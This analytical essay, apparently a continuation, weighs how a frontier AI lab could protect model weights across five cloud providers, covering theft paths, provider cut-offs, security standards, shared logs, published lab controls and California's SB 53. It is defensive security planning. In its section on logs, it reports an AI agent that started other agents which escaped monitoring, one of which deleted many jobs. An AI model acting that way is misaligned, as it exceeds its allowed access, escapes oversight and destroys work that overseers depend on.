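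With equal clouds, the same login also exposes the successor, because CoreWeave holds a recent checkpoint of it. CoreWeave's programs can also get credentials for the other four providers, so the lab has to refuse CoreWeave's tokens on each of them and look for credentials the thief has already obtained, some of which could last 12 hours. Staff would have to do this in five consoles while the thief was still copying.

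With ranked clouds, a thief needs the same five steps as with a home cloud but gets only the previous release. The lab could therefore investigate before shutting anything down.

With the lab's own layer, the damage depends on which login is stolen. A thief with a login for CoreWeave's console could restart or reinstall servers but not unlock the weights, provided that a reinstalled server fails the lab's identity check. A login for the lab's own layer is much more dangerous because the same software runs at every provider. Unless the lab gives each site separate administrators, one stolen login exposes both models everywhere.

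### Cutting off a provider within an hour

Suppose that the example lab, with a home cloud, has to cut off CoreWeave. A workable plan for the hour might be:

| Minutes | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Two people with the authority to do so declare the cut-off |
| 5 to 10 | The security team disables CoreWeave's key, closes the release route from AWS and removes CoreWeave from every trust policy |
| 10 to 25 | The serving team sends customers to the other clouds |
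| 25 to 40 | The serving team shuts down the 200 replicas and clears the disk caches |
| 40 to 60 | Somebody outside the team confirms that old credentials fail, old addresses return nothing and no traffic is leaving |

If an intruder may be reading the servers' memory, the lab should shut down the replicas before it moves the customers, even though some customers will see errors.

CoreWeave runs 200 of the 1,000 replicas, so the other clouds can take over the lab's customers there only if the lab normally needs 800 replicas or fewer. AWS runs 400, so the lab can survive losing AWS only if it normally needs 600 or fewer. A lab that is short of chips is unlikely to leave 40% of them idle.

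The lab could instead borrow machines from training. If each of the 100 training groups on AWS holds the full 12 TB of training state, it needs at least 19 servers with 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory each. Pausing the successor's training would free about 1,900 servers, enough for 475 replicas. Switching them from training to serving may well take longer than an hour, so the lab would have to prepare the software in advance.

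Losing AWS is much worse when it is the lab's home cloud. The lab loses 40% of its serving capacity, the successor model, all main training and the job that releases new models. The other clouds can keep serving the current model only if their decryption keys don't depend on AWS. The lab can limit the damage cheaply by sending one encrypted checkpoint a day to Google Cloud and keeping the key outside both companies. The transfer takes 2.7 hours, Google's staff can't decrypt the copy, and the lab loses at most about a day of training. It would still need weeks to find enough free accelerators and adapt its software to them.

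Equal clouds solve this problem for serving. If each provider runs 200 replicas, losing any one removes 20% of serving capacity. Equal clouds help less with training, because a checkpoint from Trainium doesn't run on TPUs until engineers have converted it and the training software works well there. Keeping a copy of the checkpoint on the second cloud removes only the delay of transferring it.

With ranked clouds, cutting off CoreWeave removes capacity for the previous release but not for the newest model. The drawback is that, even in normal operation, those 200 replicas never serve the newest model. Losing AWS does about as much damage as it would with a home cloud.

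Cutting off a provider is simplest with the lab's own layer. The lab removes the provider's site from the issuer's list of trusted machines, and the same procedure works for all five providers. The lab needs to run the issuer and the key service at two or more sites, or cutting off the provider that hosts them would lock the lab out of everything.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Weights that the stolen CoreWeave login exposes | Clouds where the lab must act | Capacity lost with CoreWeave | Capacity lost with AWS | Skills needed |
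|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home cloud | Model on sale | 1 | 20% of serving | 40% of serving, main training | Deep knowledge of AWS, working knowledge of the rest |
| Equal clouds | Model on sale and successor | 5 | 20% of serving | 20% of serving, a fifth of training | Deep knowledge of all five |
| Ranked clouds | Previous release | 1 | All replicas of the previous release | Half the replicas of the newest model, main training | As for a home cloud, plus people who can assess providers |
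| Own layer | None with CoreWeave's login, everything with a lab-wide one | 1 or 5 | 20% of serving | 40% of serving, main training | Running storage, identity, networks and server software |

The invented theft rates from earlier make the difference easier to weigh. Suppose again that CoreWeave has a 10% yearly chance of theft and the other four providers have 1% each. The model on sale is worth 1 unit and the successor 10, and the previous release is worth 0.2. The expected yearly loss is:

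```
home cloud:     13.5% × 1  +  1% × 10                   ≈ 0.24
equal clouds:   13.5% × 11                              ≈ 1.49
ranked clouds:  3.0% × 1   +  1% × 10  +  10.9% × 0.2   ≈ 0.15
```

Equal clouds are six times worse than a home cloud, almost entirely because the successor is at the weakest provider. The gap depends on how much more the successor is worth, which is hard to know. For example, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Anthropic's internal-only Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, or about a month's progress. But it solved 62.8% of a set of past research problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A rival would probably value the second advantage more than the first.

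The lab's own layer is harder to place on this scale, because its main risk is one break-in that reaches everything. Suppose the layer cuts the yearly chance of theft from CoreWeave from 10% to 3% and leaves the other providers at 1%. That lowers the expected loss by about 0.07 units a year compared with a home cloud. A break-in to the shared layer would mean a loss of 11 units, so the layer reduces the total expected loss only if the yearly chance of such a break-in is below about 0.6%, which is a demanding standard for software the lab has to write and patch itself.

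For the example lab, a home cloud with ranks looks best. It needs few trust links and about the same staff as the present arrangement, and it keeps the most valuable files away from the weakest providers. The lab's own layer suits a company better if it already runs data centres and rents mostly bare metal, as Anthropic increasingly does. I would choose equal clouds only if losing a provider for a few weeks would be worse than losing the successor.

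### One security team or one per cloud

A separate team for each cloud knows its provider well, and a dishonest or careless member can harm only that cloud. But separate teams are expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five people once holidays are included. With a specialist on duty for each of five providers, that comes to 25 people, before anyone does any other work. Separate teams also tend to write separate rules, and nobody is responsible for the gaps between clouds.

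A single team can see across all the providers, but it concentrates power. If its members hold the top administrative role everywhere, a thief who takes over one member's laptop may gain control of all five clouds.

In the example lab, one central team can write the rules, keep the register of copies, watch the logs and run the emergency plan. Two administrators outside that team hold the top role on each cloud, and nobody holds that role on more than one cloud. This takes ten administrators, most of whom can have other jobs. The central team can see everything but can change little without an administrator.

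In its non-binding plans of October 2024, Anthropic described a central arrangement. Engineers would define all new production infrastructure in code, the security team would review every change to it, and regular audits would check the company's cloud settings for mistakes. Anthropic said many of these measures were already in place.

### A minimum standard for providers

A provider shouldn't receive weights just because it has signed a contract. The lab needs a written standard, and the standard should get stricter as the files become more valuable:

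| What the provider would hold | What the lab requires first |
|---|---|
| An encrypted backup with the key elsewhere | Deletion records, and a test that nothing at the provider can unlock the file |
| The previous release | Servers that no other customer shares, logs of every read, a deadline for installing security updates, and written cleaning procedures |
| The model on sale | All of the above, passes in the four hourly storage tests, an egress limit, approval by the lab before provider staff get access, and a night-time contact who can shut machines down |
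| An unreleased model | All of the above, an independent audit of the building, and protection from provider insiders through hardware or, at least, the lack of any rival model business |

The last requirement would exclude most of the example lab's providers. AWS also builds models, so a lab that trains there has to either rely on confidential computing, which AWS's own chips can't fully provide, or knowingly accept the risk. Even a standard that nobody can meet is useful if it requires someone senior to formally accept the shortfall.

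When the lab writes its standard, it can check the coverage against the headings in Anthropic's May 2025 report, which groups security measures into perimeters and access, lifecycle security, monitoring, resourcing, existing guidance and audits. Resourcing is easy to forget, but a provider can have every setting right at inspection and still have too few engineers to keep it that way.

#### Exceptions

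CoreWeave would not meet this standard for the model on sale, because its storage administrators can rewrite the access rules and it would fail the fourth hourly test. The example lab would then have to move the model, change its arrangements on CoreWeave or grant an exception.

The people who need the capacity may ask for an exception but shouldn't decide on it. The head of security could decide together with an executive who isn't responsible for revenue or training schedules. Each exception should expire automatically and name the provider, the model, the missing control and a substitute. For CoreWeave, the substitute might be an alarm outside CoreWeave that goes off whenever someone edits the weight store's policy.

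Anthropic's record shows how exceptions go wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from outside contractors who rated Claude's answers ran without the filters that block biological weapons requests, according to rud.is. This covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the usual reviews had no flagged requests to examine. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. The February Risk Report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

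The failure involved misuse filters, but a weight store could fail in the same way. An exception must never disable the log that would show its effects, and someone must review every open exception on a fixed date, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### One shared set of logs

The security team needs all the records in one place to follow a thief from one cloud to another. The important ones are reads of weight files, uses of decryption keys, exchanges of identity tokens, changes to access rules, and visits by provider staff. Each cloud names identities differently, so the lab has to translate them into one list of people and programs. The team can then easily write a rule that raises an alarm when someone uses a key at a provider where no approved replica is starting.

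The logs need protection too, because they show where every copy of the weights is. Nobody who administers a weight store should be able to delete the logs. The lab should also keep a second copy of the logs with another provider, so that the security team can still read them if the lab has to cut off the first provider during an incident.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out plans to go further by gathering logs for all critical AI development in one place and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It aims to move towards this "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027. These goals are public but not binding.

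Anthropic still doesn't monitor all employees and all use on clusters with very sensitive resources. According to rud.is, one employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an AI agent an open-ended task on such a cluster. The agent started other agents that also escaped monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs disappeared, but a program that quietly read files would have left no such sign.

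### Practising a cut-off

An emergency plan that nobody has tried usually contains a step that doesn't work. The password for the emergency account may have expired, or the person who knows how to move customers may be asleep.

The example lab could begin by revoking a test credential on each cloud and measuring how long it keeps working. It could then take one small Region offline at a quiet hour, and later a whole provider. Two exercises a year for each of five providers makes ten, enough for most of the staff on duty to take part in at least one. A lab that never has spare capacity will be tempted to skip taking a whole provider offline, although a real emergency would disrupt its work far more.

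One hour is an ambitious target for shutting off a whole provider, which involves hundreds of servers and a fifth of the lab's customers. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data platform to get a key that let them send prompts to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. That was fast, but Anthropic had to shut off only one key, and the contractors had by then been able to reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks.

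### What labs have published

The most detailed public account of how a frontier lab protects its weights is an appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic considers six kinds of attack: on staff devices, on suppliers, on buildings, on cloud infrastructure, on permissions, and by moving data out. It lists ten controls. Apart from egress limits, they are:

| Control | Does it carry over to a new provider? |
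|---|---|
| A second employee approves access to weights | Yes, if the provider's logins go through the lab's approval system |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Yes, because it works on the device |
| Staff log in with physical security keys | Yes, if they sign in through the lab's identity system |
| Only approved devices can log in to systems with weights | Yes, on the same condition |
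| Nobody can write weights to storage outside the perimeter | No, the lab has to rebuild it with each cloud's policy tools |
| Privileged identities log in again every hour | Only if the provider lets the lab set the limit |
| Network barriers separate more and less sensitive systems | No, the lab has to rebuild them |
| Central monitoring looks for unusual activity | Only if the provider supplies the logs |
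| Sensitive systems refuse requests from unapproved networks | No, and the control may be weaker, as it is on CoreWeave |

The second column is an inference from how the clouds work, since Anthropic doesn't describe its controls provider by provider. It suggests that protections for laptops and logins extend easily to new sites, while those closest to the weights need new work at each one. The controls at a newly added provider are therefore likely to be the least tested.

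The August 2026 successor lists the same ten controls. thezvi objects that Anthropic still applies only its ASL-3 protections, which don't cover attacks by states that target the company, although it now has a more capable model, Model 2, whose theft would be extremely bad. He has a point, but Anthropic did take one extra precaution with Model 2. It applied the ranked design within the company by trying the model in a limited deployment in places with better controls before putting it into wide internal use.

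For models on sale, there is little sign of ranking. In February 2026, Anthropic listed the same four channels (Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex, Azure and its own service) for Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and for Haiku 4.5, which didn't need ASL-3 protections. Claude Gov, the version for national security work, was available only on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Anthropic may still rank the machines behind its own service without saying so, since the list shows channels, not buildings.

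OpenAI described its research infrastructure in June 2024, when Azure was its home cloud. Microsoft's directory service handled staff identities. Several people had to approve access to the weight storage, which had private connections to the research environment. Research machines could reach only a list of approved internet destinations. The account is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since signed up with several other providers, where it can't simply reuse controls that depend on Microsoft's directory and network.

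#### Anthropic's isolated environments

The strictest top rank would be a network with no outside connection. Anthropic has been testing this idea as one of two "moonshot" security projects that it chose by April 2026. On 5 May, it moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that the same staff could work on ordinary improvements across the company, which it expected to do more for safety in the meantime. In the same update, Anthropic announced doubts about isolated networks. These came from early discussions, and it hoped that finishing the phase would give it a firmer view.

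Besides building its prototype, Anthropic had by 19 October looked at which systems would take longest to adapt to a network without outside connections, and listed the controls it would need. It has begun adding some of those controls to its ordinary environments. It hasn't published how much the prototype reduced productivity, which is the figure another lab would most want to know.

Starting with inference, as Anthropic plans to, is sensible because a serving cluster can run with one narrow connection, while research needs hundreds of people who try new software every day.

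The other moonshot helps a lab that rents from companies it doesn't fully trust. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. If an intruder or a provider swapped in an altered model, its answers should fail the check. The check does not stop anyone from copying the real weights.

#### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

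The law doesn't prescribe the practices. A lab can comply without naming its providers, counting its copies or explaining which models go where. It may also leave out details to protect trade secrets or its own security if it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about its framework.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so the example lab wouldn't have to report it under this rule if somebody copied its successor model and used it to catch up commercially.

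Anthropic says in its main safety policy that separate compliance frameworks deal with SB 53, and its *Voluntary Commitments* names a Frontier Compliance Framework. That framework is the place to start for what Anthropic is legally bound to do about its weights, because the goals in the policy's roadmap are explicitly not hard commitments.

### Resilience and scarce capacity

The security case for using several providers is that one provider's failure doesn't stop the lab. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance a year of being unavailable for more than a week because of a technical disaster, a contract dispute or a government order. A lab with one provider then has a 1% chance a year of stopping. With five providers that fail independently, the chance that all fail together is practically zero, although the chance of losing at least one rises to 4.9%.

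Extra providers make the lab's service more resilient but its weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to breach only one provider that holds them. The lab can get most of the benefit without most of the danger by spreading its current commercial model across providers and keeping the next model with one provider, with a locked backup elsewhere. Extra providers improve resilience only if the shared parts, such as the token issuer and the key service, don't all run on the same cloud.

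Many people in the industry would object that this discussion has little practical use, because labs put models wherever they can find machines. There is strong evidence that they do. When demand exceeded Anthropic's plans, it signed with a direct competitor and then with a week-old cloud company. Anthropic added its goals for data centre and platform security when its bare-metal deployments were already growing.

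Scarcity mostly determines which providers a lab signs with, and has less influence over which model runs on which machines. Every lab has work that doesn't need the best weights, such as serving older models, testing software or generating practice data with small models. If the example lab moves that work to its weaker providers, it frees machines at the stronger ones for the successor without leaving any accelerators idle. This stops working when customers want only the newest model, or when the only block of machines large enough for the next training run belongs to a weak provider.

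A minimum standard also means losing some capacity. If CoreWeave's machines stood idle for six weeks while the lab checked them, the lab would lose about 2.3% of its yearly serving capacity. It could avoid most of that loss by starting early, since labs often sign contracts months before the machines arrive. Labs also have the most influence over a provider's security before they sign.
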